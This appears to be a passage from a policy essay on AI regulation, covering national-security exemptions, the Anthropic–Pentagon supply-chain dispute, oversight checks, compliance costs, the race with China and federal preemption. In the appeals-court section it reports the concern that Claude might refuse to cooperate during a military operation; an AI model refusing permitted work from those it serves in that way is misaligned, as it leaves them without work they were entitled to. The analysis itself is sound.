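Governments mostly exempt their own security work from AI law. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether a public agency or a private contractor uses them. The Council of Europe's convention has similar gaps. California's SB 53 regulates developers but not the agencies that buy from them, and its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out lawful activity by the federal government.

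Suppose a European interior ministry wants Alder's assistant to search millions of posts and list the likely organizers of a protest. If the police run the search, the AI Act may treat the system as high-risk, and from December 2027 the police would have to assess its effect on people's rights. If an intelligence agency runs the same search for national security, the act doesn't apply. The protesters would have to rely on the constitution, human rights treaties and whatever law governs the agency.

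Such exemptions exist because a spy agency can't publish its targets and the EU's treaties leave national security to member states. But secrecy doesn't justify skipping an assessment, because an agency could classify it and let an inspector with a security clearance check it. European courts have also refused to accept claims of national security automatically. In 2020 the EU's top court ruled that EU privacy law still applied when Britain made phone companies hand over customers' data in bulk to its intelligence agencies.

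### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, is the clearest case so far of a government using its power against an AI developer. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts.

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the department asked it to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It said that Claude couldn't reliably carry out autonomous warfare, and that AI makes possible forms of surveillance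 that existing law wasn't written to address.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to back down. If it didn't, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security needs. Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. On March 3, the government formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, and Anthropic sued in two courts.

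| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court and date | Federal district court in California, August 27 | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), September 25 |
| Ruling | Illegal | Lawful, by two votes to one |
| Latest position | Permanently blocked | In force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

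The California judge found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it, in violation of the First Amendment. Once the department has deployed a model, Anthropic can't alter it, shut it down, or see what users ask it. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The day after the formal designation, a senior defense official wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

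The appeals court reached a different result on much the same record. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority asked only whether the department's decision was reasonable. It thought the risk that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and cost lives was sufficient, even if Anthropic meant no harm. The dissenting judge read the statute as requiring malice. The majority also held that the order resulted from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not from its public statements, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

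The department can still bar Anthropic's products from its contracts. Trump's February ban no longer applies to other agencies, and some, including NASA, had begun using the Mythos model by the spring. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely, because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

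America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* makes a serious argument for the government's side. It says that officials who answer to the president and the public should decide how to fight wars, and that a supplier who can withhold critical technology is a risk whatever its intentions. Few people would want a software company to be able to veto a missile defense. But the department could have dealt with that risk by buying from someone else, which the California judge said it was free to do. Cutting the company off from contractors' unrelated business went much further.

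Neither side's position protects Americans from surveillance very well. Anthropic's limits existed only in a contract that it had no technical means of enforcing, and Hegseth told the company that other vendors had never raised such concerns. Limits that a buyer can avoid by changing supplier should be set in law. Amodei has proposed that Congress ban fully autonomous weapons within the United States and stop agencies from buying personal data in bulk from private companies for surveillance. He has also proposed laws that would give anyone facing government action, such as a prosecution, access to AI at least as capable as the government's, and that could give courts or review panels an off switch for autonomous weapons.

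The case also weakens the argument that governments will behave better if nobody gives them power over AI. The Pentagon used procurement law, and the Commerce Department used export law in June. Governments can already coerce developers under existing laws, so a dedicated AI law with clear limits could protect companies from abuse better than having no AI law.

### How well do the safeguards work?

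Court review helped Anthropic, but slowly. The California judge issued a preliminary injunction, but her final ruling came six months after the ban. Judges also defer to the executive on security. When the appeals court refused to suspend the designation in April, it weighed one company's financial losses against having judges manage military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Secret review is weaker still. Between 1979 and 2012, the American court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance granted more than 33,900 applications and rejected 11. The government rewrote some applications after judges objected, but the targets had no lawyer to argue against any of them.

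Reports to Congress are a weak check if officials leave out important information. Before using section 3252, the defense secretary must find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and must explain the decision to congressional committees. Hegseth sent the committees letters that didn't describe any alternatives the department had considered. In the case under the other statute, the appeals court treated the department's failure to follow required procedures as a harmless error. Such requirements won't restrain officials much if they can ignore them and still win in court. Congress could fix this by making an order lapse automatically if the required notice is late or incomplete.

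Legislators also ask harder questions when the other party holds the White House. Democrats have signaled that next year they will examine AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents and federal agencies' use of AI surveillance tools, according to Lau and colleagues. That oversight could fade if one party won both Congress and the White House again, so independent inspectors with fixed terms would be more dependable.

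A sunset clause makes a power expire unless legislators renew it. Congress attached one to Section 215 of the Patriot Act, passed after the September 11 attacks, which the government secretly used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress renewed the section in 2010 and 2011, when few people knew about the bulk collection. The clause led to reform only after Edward Snowden revealed the collection to the public in 2013. The next deadline forced a vote, and Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

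Few AI proposals include an expiry date. One exception, a June draft of the federal Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws on model development for only three years (Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). An expiry date would also suit emergency powers over models, as long as the government had to publish each order and its reasons, with classified details removed. Voters received no such explanation of the June order against Anthropic.

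### Asking the public

Companies are better than citizens at using public consultation, which makes it a weaker remedy for regulatory capture. A 2006 study by Jason and Susan Yackee of more than 30 American regulations and almost 1,700 comments on them found that agencies tended to change their final rules to suit businesses, but not other commenters. Nearly 1,000 people and organizations took part in drafting the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, but model providers also had their own workshops with the experts writing it. The drafters needed the providers' knowledge, and companies can gain influence through this kind of dependence.

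A citizens' assembly avoids some of this by choosing its members by lot, as for a jury, and paying them to hear evidence and deliberate. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended liberalizing abortion law, and about two-thirds of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-citizen climate convention unfiltered, but he rejected some and parliament weakened others. In 2024, Belgium convened 60 randomly chosen residents to discuss AI.

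Members of a citizens' assembly are chosen by lot, so companies cannot influence them by funding election campaigns. But the organizers choose the question and the experts, so a government or an industry could still steer the result. An assembly seems best suited to questions of value, such as how much delay is worth a given reduction in risk or whether police should use AI to monitor protests. It would be a poor way to set a compute threshold. A government should have to reply publicly to each recommendation so that it cannot simply ignore the inconvenient ones.

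Opinion polls reach more people but give them less chance to think. In spring 2025 Gallup asked Americans to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9 percent chose speed. When asked who should test AI for safety, 72 percent chose independent experts and 48 percent chose the government. The first question didn't mention any particular rule or cost, so the answers show a general preference for caution rather than support for a specific bill.

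In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 58 percent of American adults worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21 percent worried more that it would go too far. Yet 62 percent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59 percent had little or no confidence in companies to develop it responsibly.

Concern seems to have grown since then. In an NBC exit poll at the November 2026 midterms, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good (NDTV Profit). The 56 percent who called the subject crucial or a major factor in their vote were asked about "AI and data centers" together, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, so they include people mainly angry about a nearby data center or their electricity bill. Politicians who treat that result as a mandate for any particular AI law are reading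 too much into it.

### Sharing the gains

If AGI did most office work, the companies that owned it could become rich enough to overpower any regulator, so some accountability proposals address income as well as law. Amodei suggests starting with better official statistics on job losses, then insurance for workers who have to take lower-paid jobs and tax breaks for employers who avoid layoffs. If demand for labor fell permanently, he would consider a universal basic income, financed by taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains, or an investment account for every citizen. In 2021 Sam Altman proposed an annual tax of 2.5 percent on the value of large companies, payable in shares, with the proceeds going to every adult. A company worth $1 trillion would owe $25 billion a year, or about $95 for each American adult. The AI industry would have to be much larger to replace anyone's wages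 this way, but the shares would also give the public a stake in the companies. The rules would have to specify who could vote those shares, since a president who controlled them would have another way to pressure a developer.

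## Does regulation slow innovation?

Critics of regulation warn that it will shrink the gains from AI, leaving less to share. They argue that compliance is expensive, products arrive late, small firms suffer most, research moves abroad and China catches up. One of these complaints can be true of a law when the others are not. For example, publishing a safety framework costs a large developer very little, while a mandatory 90-day wait would involve almost no paperwork but could cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

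### The cost of complying

Moritz Laurer and his colleagues estimated in 2021 that the EU's AI Act would add up to 17 percent to the cost of a high-risk AI system if its developer had none of the required practices in place. Critics of the act often quote the figure without those limits. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a paper on how companies might sidestep the act, repeats it, along with a figure of up to €400,000 for some systems. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026), which argues for automating compliance, also repeats the 17 percent figure. Germany's Federal Statistical Office later put the cost of compliance for a high-risk system at roughly $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year afterward, according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*.

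Compliance costs like these could put a ten-person company that sells hiring software out of business. They would also give it a reason to redesign or relabel the product to keep it off the high-risk list. But all the estimates are forecasts, because the high-risk duties don't begin until December 2027, and none of the estimates concerns training a large model.

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) gives the most detailed estimate of compliance costs for large models, based on a stricter draft of the act. The estimate includes five extra staff on San Francisco salaries for at least three months, an outside evaluation costing €100,000 to €410,000, and €360,000 for documentation and quality management. The total is about €1.4 million for a model trained with 10^26 operations, or 0.07 percent of the €2 billion needed to build it. For a model trained with 10^24 operations,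 the share is 1.34 percent.

The Future Society is a nonprofit that was arguing for stricter rules, and five people for a few months now looks like a small team for testing a frontier model. The estimate also left out the cost of protecting the model's weights from theft, as the final act requires. Even if the estimate were ten times too low, though, compliance would cost less than 1 percent of the investment in the largest model. Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, also thought big companies could mostly manage even the heaviest duties in the draft he reviewed in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, though he had other objections to it.

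Staff may be a bigger constraint than money. Few people know how to test whether a model would deceive its developer, and many of them could be working on the next model instead. Estimates based on salaries don't include that lost work.

There appears to be no public official estimate of what SB 53 costs developers. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis covers costs to the state, such as the Labor Commissioner's work on whistleblower complaints. The closest federal figure is for a rule the Commerce Department proposed in 2024, which would have required developers of the most advanced models to report every quarter. The department expected the reporting to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each.

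Business groups called that far too low. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, relays one estimate of $570,000 to $815,500 per company per year, from the head of a firm that helps shops accept cryptocurrency. Rinehart also asked three chatbots to act as a compliance officer, and their estimates ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours for the first year. Chatbot estimates are weak evidence, but the official ones aren't much better. When the Government Accountability Office reviewed 200 federal paperwork estimates in 2018, it found one too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

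Paperwork costs an economy more when a law covers many businesses. California's economists expected new privacy rules on risk assessments and automated decisions to cost about $1 billion in their first year, because between 13,000 and 52,000 companies might have to comply. Conversely, the European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) promised savings of up to €5 billion by 2029 from simplifying digital rules in general. eeNews Europe's *EU digital package promises €155B in savings* attributes €225 million a year of the expected savings to simpler documentation for smaller firms. Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) calls the savings estimates overly simplistic and one-sided, and argues that other effects could outweigh them. Whoever is right about the savings, a disclosure law that covers a dozen developers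 can't produce costs on that scale.

### Products that reach Europe late

Europeans get some AI products late or not at all. Marketplace's *Regulating the tech sector in the AI era* (2026) lists Apple's new Siri, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's assistant dots, which had all launched in the United States by October but were largely missing from the EU.

The best documented case is the delay of Apple's new Siri in Europe. In June, Apple said EU regulators had rejected all its proposals for bringing the assistant to iPhones and iPads (Stan, 2026, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*). The dispute concerns the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires Apple to open its devices to rival services. Apple says the law would force it to let any AI system read messages and make purchases without constant supervision. iDNES.cz's *Chytřejší Siri s AI se v Evropě zatím odkládá*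 quotes a spokesperson's reply to Reuters that withholding Siri was Apple's decision alone.

The EU's competition law, rather than the AI Act, seems to be delaying the new Siri on the iPhone. The AI Act applies equally to the Mac, where Europeans can already use the new Siri. The competition law treats the iPhone and iPad, but not the Mac, as dominant products, so Apple has to open them to rivals such as ChatGPT and Claude. Heute's *Apple-KI* reports that the iPhone version will arrive in late March 2027 at best, and that Apple's previous set of AI features reached the EU almost five months late in 2025. If the law eventually gives Europeans a choice of assistants, they will have gained something from the delay, but for now they have to go without the new Siri on their iPhones.

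The research group GovAI found that companies delayed or blocked 11 percent of advanced language model releases in Europe compared with the United States, according to Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026). The group blames data protection rules. In this figure, a two-week delay counts the same as a permanent absence.

Smaller firms report delays in developing products as well as launching them. *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* (Jones, 2025) describes a survey by the App Association, a trade group that has received much of its funding from Apple. Nearly 60 percent of small European technology companies said regulation had delayed their product development, but so did 44 percent of small American ones. The gap of about 16 points is a better measure of Europe's disadvantage than the 60 percent, though it relies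 on companies' own opinions of what slowed them down.

The evidence on what users lose is firmer. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority made OpenAI block ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while people in Italy turned to tools for getting around the block. People rely on these models far more now than they did then.

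A frontier developer that launches late in Europe loses sales, but its researchers in California keep working. Rules slow the development of frontier AI only if they limit training or the use of models to build new ones, and none of the EU measures behind these delays does either.

### Apps and investment after the GDPR

Economists have studied the side effects of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, more than those of any other technology law. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. More than a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate at which new apps appeared fell by 47.2 percent. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much, so people in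 Europe and elsewhere lost some apps they would have used. Using a model, Janßen and colleagues estimate that the long-run loss to consumers is 32 percent of the benefit they got from apps.

Konrad Kollnig and Reuben Binns, computer scientists at Oxford, dispute this in *Response* (2022), pointing out that the study has no control group of apps that the law didn't affect. In Apple's store, the natural comparison, the number of apps fell by about 8 percent before the law and about 10 percent after it. Google was also purging old and low-quality apps at the time, and its store lost 116,654 apps in a single day more than a month before the law took effect.

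The purge better explains the loss of old apps than the shortage of new ones, although Google's stricter reviews may have kept some new apps out. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. Europe evidently lost some products because of the law, though nobody knows how many.

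Studies with a comparison group reached similar conclusions. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman found that the number of venture capital deals in the EU fell by about a quarter relative to the United States after the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites used 15 percent fewer outside suppliers of tracking and advertising tools in the week after the GDPR took effect. The market for those tools also became 17 percent more concentrated, with Google gaining share, but both changes had faded by the end of the year.

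The GDPR is a good guide to the AI Act's high-risk rules, which will also apply to thousands of small firms with little money for lawyers, but a poor guide to frontier laws. Training a model with 10^26 operations costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more, so an extra million or two for compliance won't keep a company out. The American laws also exempt smaller developers from their heavier duties. Small firms that build products on other companies' models could still suffer, because they have fewer models to choose from whenever a developer keeps one out of Europe.

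In July 2025, the chief executives of 44 European companies, including Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and the AI developer Mistral, asked the European Commission to delay the AI Act for two years, according to SiliconANGLE's *Europe’s biggest companies call for two-year pause on EU’s landmark AI Act* (2025). They said its unclear, overlapping rules would discourage investment. The companies would benefit from lighter rules, but large companies wouldn't normally ask to delay a law that protected them from competitors.

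### Would the work move elsewhere?

In 2024 OpenAI warned that SB 1047, the bill Governor Newsom vetoed, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Moving would give companies only a limited escape, because frontier laws mostly apply wherever a company offers its models. The EU's act covers any company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate even partly in the state. No frontier developer appears to have left California because of SB 53, though the law is less than a year old and requires little of developers.

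Older evidence suggests that mild rules rarely drive an industry abroad. In 1995 Adam Jaffe and three other economists reviewed research on American environmental regulation, which manufacturers had long said would send factories overseas. They found little evidence of a large effect on competitiveness, partly because complying was a small share of most manufacturers' costs. Complying with AI disclosure laws is also a small share of most developers' costs.

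Tighter restrictions can shift research. In 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for work on human embryonic stem cells. Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern found that American research in the field then ran 35 to 40 percent below the expected level. Most of the shortfall came in the first three years, and the recovery depended partly on Americans working with partners abroad. A ban on training large models, like the one in the Sanders and Casar bill, would be much stricter than a funding limit. Developers couldn't move their data centers abroad quickly, but researchers can move quickly.

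### The race with China

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, opens by calling for the removal of "red tape and onerous regulation". CSIS describes the administration's aim as winning the global AI race, particularly against China. On this view, AI will determine which country leads economically and militarily, so a rule that delays American labs by a month lets China gain a month on them.

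The administration hasn't fully followed its own argument. After Anthropic restricted access to Mythos in April 2026, Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said the White House might make sure that companies released such models only "after they've been proven safe". But the order issued in June made the process voluntary.

Amodei fears the same outcome but draws a different conclusion. He calls a halt or pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He would slow American labs somewhat, keep advanced chips out of China through export controls, and negotiate with Beijing on safety. He praises the White House for setting up a hotline with China to report AI incidents. The chip controls would preserve the American lead, and labs would give up part of it to improve safety. Export controls also hold back Anthropic's Chinese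 competitors, so he isn't a neutral judge of them.

The plan depends on how far the United States is ahead of China. At the start of 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. In 2025 it found that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it could identify, and China about 15 percent. Those machines made up only 10 to 20 percent of the world's total, and Chinese owners may be more secretive.

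A single 90-day delay would use up less than half of a seven-month lead. If American labs had to wait 90 days before each new generation of models and Chinese labs kept up their pace, the lead would disappear during the third wait. But slowing the American labs would probably slow the Chinese labs too, though by less, because developers who follow learn from the leaders' published methods and model outputs.

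Since 2023, China has required a security assessment and registration before a company offers many generative AI services to the public, and regulators had registered about 300 by the end of 2024. ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri* notes that the new Siri is unavailable in both the EU and China, where Apple is still working through the requirements. China's developers have stayed within months of the frontier under this form of prior approval. The assessment largely concerns political content and does not cover unreleased research, so it is lighter than the licensing of dangerous models that some Americans propose.

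A seven-month lead could be decisive if the first company to achieve recursive self-improvement gained a permanent advantage over everyone else. If AI spreads more like electricity, countries will gain mainly by using it, and a few months will matter little. The first possibility strengthens the case for hurrying, but it is also the one in which a careless American lab would do the most damage. Either way, the race with China is a weak argument against safety frameworks and audits, which take little time, but a serious one against repeated delays or a ban that only one country adopts.

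### Trust, backlash and the price of caution

Some industries have wanted regulation because customers were afraid of their products. In the 1920s, American aircraft makers and airlines lobbied for federal safety rules, and Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926. American airlines carried about 6,000 passengers that year and 173,000 in 1929. The act was not the only reason for this growth, since Charles Lindbergh's 1927 flight across the Atlantic made flying fashionable and government airmail contracts paid for many of the routes.

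Medicine offers evidence on both sides. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress required drug makers to prove that their products worked. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs introduced each year had fallen by more than half. Some of that decline probably had other causes, because the number also fell in Britain in those years. But the law also gave doctors a reason to trust a new drug beyond its maker's word, a benefit that economists find much harder to measure than the drop in new drugs.

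Parker Rogers compared types of medical device for which the Food and Drug Administration loosened its approval rules with types whose rules stayed the same. Inventors produced more and better devices where the rules were looser, and small firms benefited most. Serious injuries and deaths from defective devices didn't measurably rise. For some devices they fell, and Rogers thinks manufacturers took more care because lighter regulation exposed them to more lawsuits. The agency had chosen devices whose risks it already understood, so the result is evidence against keeping strict approval rules once risks are well understood. It is much weaker evidence about new technologies such as frontier models, whose risks nobody understands well.

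Nobody has shown that AI rules bring in customers. Hundreds of millions of people took up chatbots before any AI law covered them. Europe's experience counts against strong claims on either side. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 20 percent of EU businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, with Denmark at 42 percent and Romania at about 5 percent. The AI Act applies to both countries, so it can't explain that difference. The Next Web's *Why EU business AI adoption is rising and still not catching up* attributes success to habits such as committed senior managers and a willingness to pay for infrastructure before measuring the returns. Rules could matter more to hospitals and banks than to students, because hospitals and banks must answer to patients or regulators for the software they buy, and an audit report might decide whether they buy it.

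Advocates of early rules also argue that such rules can prevent a backlash. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 led American regulators to tighten their requirements, which made reactors slower and more expensive to build. Regulators approved no new construction until 2012. Utilities had been canceling reactors before the accident because of rising costs and slowing demand for electricity, so the accident made an existing decline worse. The 1962 drug law likewise followed a disaster that happened mostly abroad. On a smaller scale, the EU's new ban followed the scandal over Grok's sexual images, and the Hugging Face break-in prompted California to reconsider SB 53. An AI disaster that killed thousands would probably produce much cruder law.

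Common rules can also make it easier for a company to be careful, because it no longer loses customers to a rival that skips the same test. Amodei argues that competition sometimes rewards safety even without regulation. He writes that when new recruits told rival companies they had chosen Anthropic because of a particular practice, those companies nearly always became more interested in it. He calls this a race to the top, but accepts that commercial competition also discourages safety. In 2026 the pressure against safety looked stronger, since Anthropic and three other leading developers retreated from their promises to pause.

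### What three duties would cost

The available figures are crude, but they differ so much that precision isn't needed. They can be applied to two of the invented developers and a start-up. Alder has $20 billion in annual revenue. Birch has no revenue and spends about $1 billion of its investors' money a year. The start-up sells hiring software and takes in $2 million a year.

Estimates of the cost of complying with a disclosure law range from about $34,000 to $815,500. The low figure is the Commerce Department's estimate of 333 hours, priced at the $100.61 an hour that California's economists assumed for lawyers. For a yearly audit, the low figure is The Future Society's €100,000 for an outside evaluation. No price for a frontier AI audit is public, so the high figure is the $25 million that Enron paid Arthur Andersen for its audit in 2000.

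Suppose a new model would add 5 percent to Alder's revenue. A 90-day wait would then cost Alder $247 million. Birch has no sales to lose, so its loss would be whatever part of its spending the wait wasted. Birch spends that same amount, $247 million, in 90 days.

| Duty | Alder | Birch | Hiring start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure law | At most 0.004% of revenue | At most 0.08% of spending, probably less because it owes only basic reports | Nothing under frontier laws |
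| Yearly audit | At most 0.13% of revenue | Not required; up to 2.5% of spending if it were | Not required |
| 90-day wait | 1.2% of revenue | Up to 25% of spending | Nothing directly |
| EU high-risk rules, from December 2027 | About 0.003% of revenue for each high-risk product | Nothing unless it sells such a product | 30% of revenue in the first year |

The start-up has by far the heaviest burden for its size, and that burden comes from rules about hiring software, which are unrelated to AGI. Lawmakers who worry about small firms would help them more by simplifying those rules than by weakening frontier laws.

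Alder's disclosure costs could rise. Large developers must pay proportional shares, not yet set, of the running costs of New York's new AI office, and each state with its own version of the law adds some legal work. New York limits duplicate work by accepting a system card, which Alder would publish anyway, in place of a separate report.

The wait is the only duty that could threaten Birch. The lab would still have to pay for staff and rented chips, and its investors might lose patience. But its researchers could use older models or do safety work during the wait, so the actual loss would be well below 25 percent. Alder's cost also depends on how the law counts the days. If Alder would have spent 60 of them testing the model anyway, and the law counted that testing toward the wait, the wait would add only 30 days and cost about $82 million.

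## Should states, nations or international bodies set the rules?

A frontier developer in San Francisco is subject to rules from California, the federal government and, if it sells in Europe, the EU. All three seek to regulate the same few companies, so somebody has to decide whose rules take priority when they differ. In the United States, this dispute has shaped nearly every serious federal proposal since 2025.

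### Ceilings and floors

Valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, a principle called preemption. Congress can also specify how much room it leaves to the states. If it sets a floor, states may impose stricter requirements. The federal minimum wage works this way, and many states require employers to pay more. If Congress sets a ceiling, states may not impose stricter requirements.

Suppose a federal law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and a state gives them 48. If the federal law is a floor, the developer has 48 hours in that state. If it is a ceiling, the state's rule is void and the developer has 72 hours everywhere. A federal law can also bar state rules without setting any of its own, which leaves the subject unregulated.

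In 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation to a large budget bill. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that it would have covered AI models, AI systems and automated decisions, and that its supporters shortened it to five years in search of a compromise. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting to keep it. An attempt to put a similar block into the annual defense bill failed later that year, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

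### Overriding states without Congress

President Trump then tried executive action, issuing an order on December 11, 2025. The order does not itself override any state law, according to Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026). It directed the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband program, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

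The one lawsuit that followed concerned Colorado's AI Act, which was about discrimination. xAI sued the state on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department moved to join the case later that month. The department argued that the act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it made companies prevent unintended differences in outcomes between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) says this appears to be the government's first attempt to strike down a state AI law since the order. Axios asked whether the suit was part of the work the order had set in motion, but got no reply (*Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026).

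Colorado replaced the act in May, before any court had ruled. The administration doesn't appear to have sued over the frontier laws in California, New York or Illinois. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement that would treat laws like Colorado's as already preempted wherever they conflict with federal regulation. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission doesn't have the power to do this.

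Political pressure achieved more than litigation. Utah's HB 286 would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. A House committee passed it without dissent, but on February 12 the White House wrote to the state's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable. The bill died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill's Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, later beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5 percent to 30.5 percent, so the letter evidently didn't turn most Republican primary voters against him.

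### The June draft and the July bill

In June 2026 Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would bar states from regulating AI development for three years in exchange for federal disclosure rules and licensed auditors. Charlie Bullock (2026) reviewed the draft for the Institute for Law & AI in *Congress Should Do Something*. He called it the best publicly introduced federal framework for frontier AI safety, but judged that it would do more harm than good as written.

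Bullock objected to the scope of the preemption. The draft would have barred state laws "specifically regulating" the development of a model, a phrase that appears in no existing preemption statute. He expects that courts would look at what a law does and ignore how the state labels it. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law reserved to the federal government. By the same logic, a state rule about how companies offer chatbots to children could be preempted if a company could obey it only by retraining the model. Texas's ban on developing systems meant to produce child abuse material would almost certainly have been preempted too.

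Bullock worried even more about the block's effect on laws that states hadn't written yet. A three-year block would cover the legislative sessions of 2027 to 2029, when he expects the dangers to become harder to deny. He would have accepted a narrower trade, in which federal rules on audits, disclosure and incidents replaced state rules on those subjects.

The FRONTIER Act, which the same two sponsors introduced in July, comes closer to that. Section 9 of the House text (*The FRONTIER Act*, 2026) would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States could still apply general laws that don't target AI developers, regulate the businesses and people who use AI, protect minors, and set terms for their own purchases. The bill drops the draft's three-year limit, so these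 restrictions on states would last until Congress removed them.

The bill's limit on state rules may also cover more companies than its federal duties do. Those duties start at 10^26 training operations, while Section 9 protects any company that builds an AI model. A court might read the limit as applying only to frontier models, because the bill defines catastrophic risk by reference to them. Otherwise, Cedar, the hypothetical efficient lab below the threshold, would have no federal duties, and no state could impose equivalent ones.

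The ceiling has gaps, though. On November 18 Governor Newsom published recommendations for strengthening California's law. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, order emergency shutdowns, and cap the use of recursive self-improvement. Section 9 would clearly block the testing requirement. It doesn't mention shutdown orders or caps, so California might keep those. But a developer would argue that they interfere with the commerce secretary's emergency powers.

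### Two plans for a floor

On November 19 Trahan released a summary of her revised bill, which replaces the ceiling with "floor preemption". The full text isn't public.

The same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) says the bill would require frontier developers to have safety frameworks and report incidents, with civil penalties and a limited emergency power to stop dangerous models. Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy stresses that it would leave room for Utah's own safeguards. Beyer says the sponsors are still asking experts for comments, so the details could change.

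| Proposal | What states could not do | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze in the 2025 budget bill | Enforce most laws regulating AI models or automated decisions | Ten years, later cut to five |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Specifically regulate the development of AI models | Three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Impose new duties on developers in three areas | No end date |
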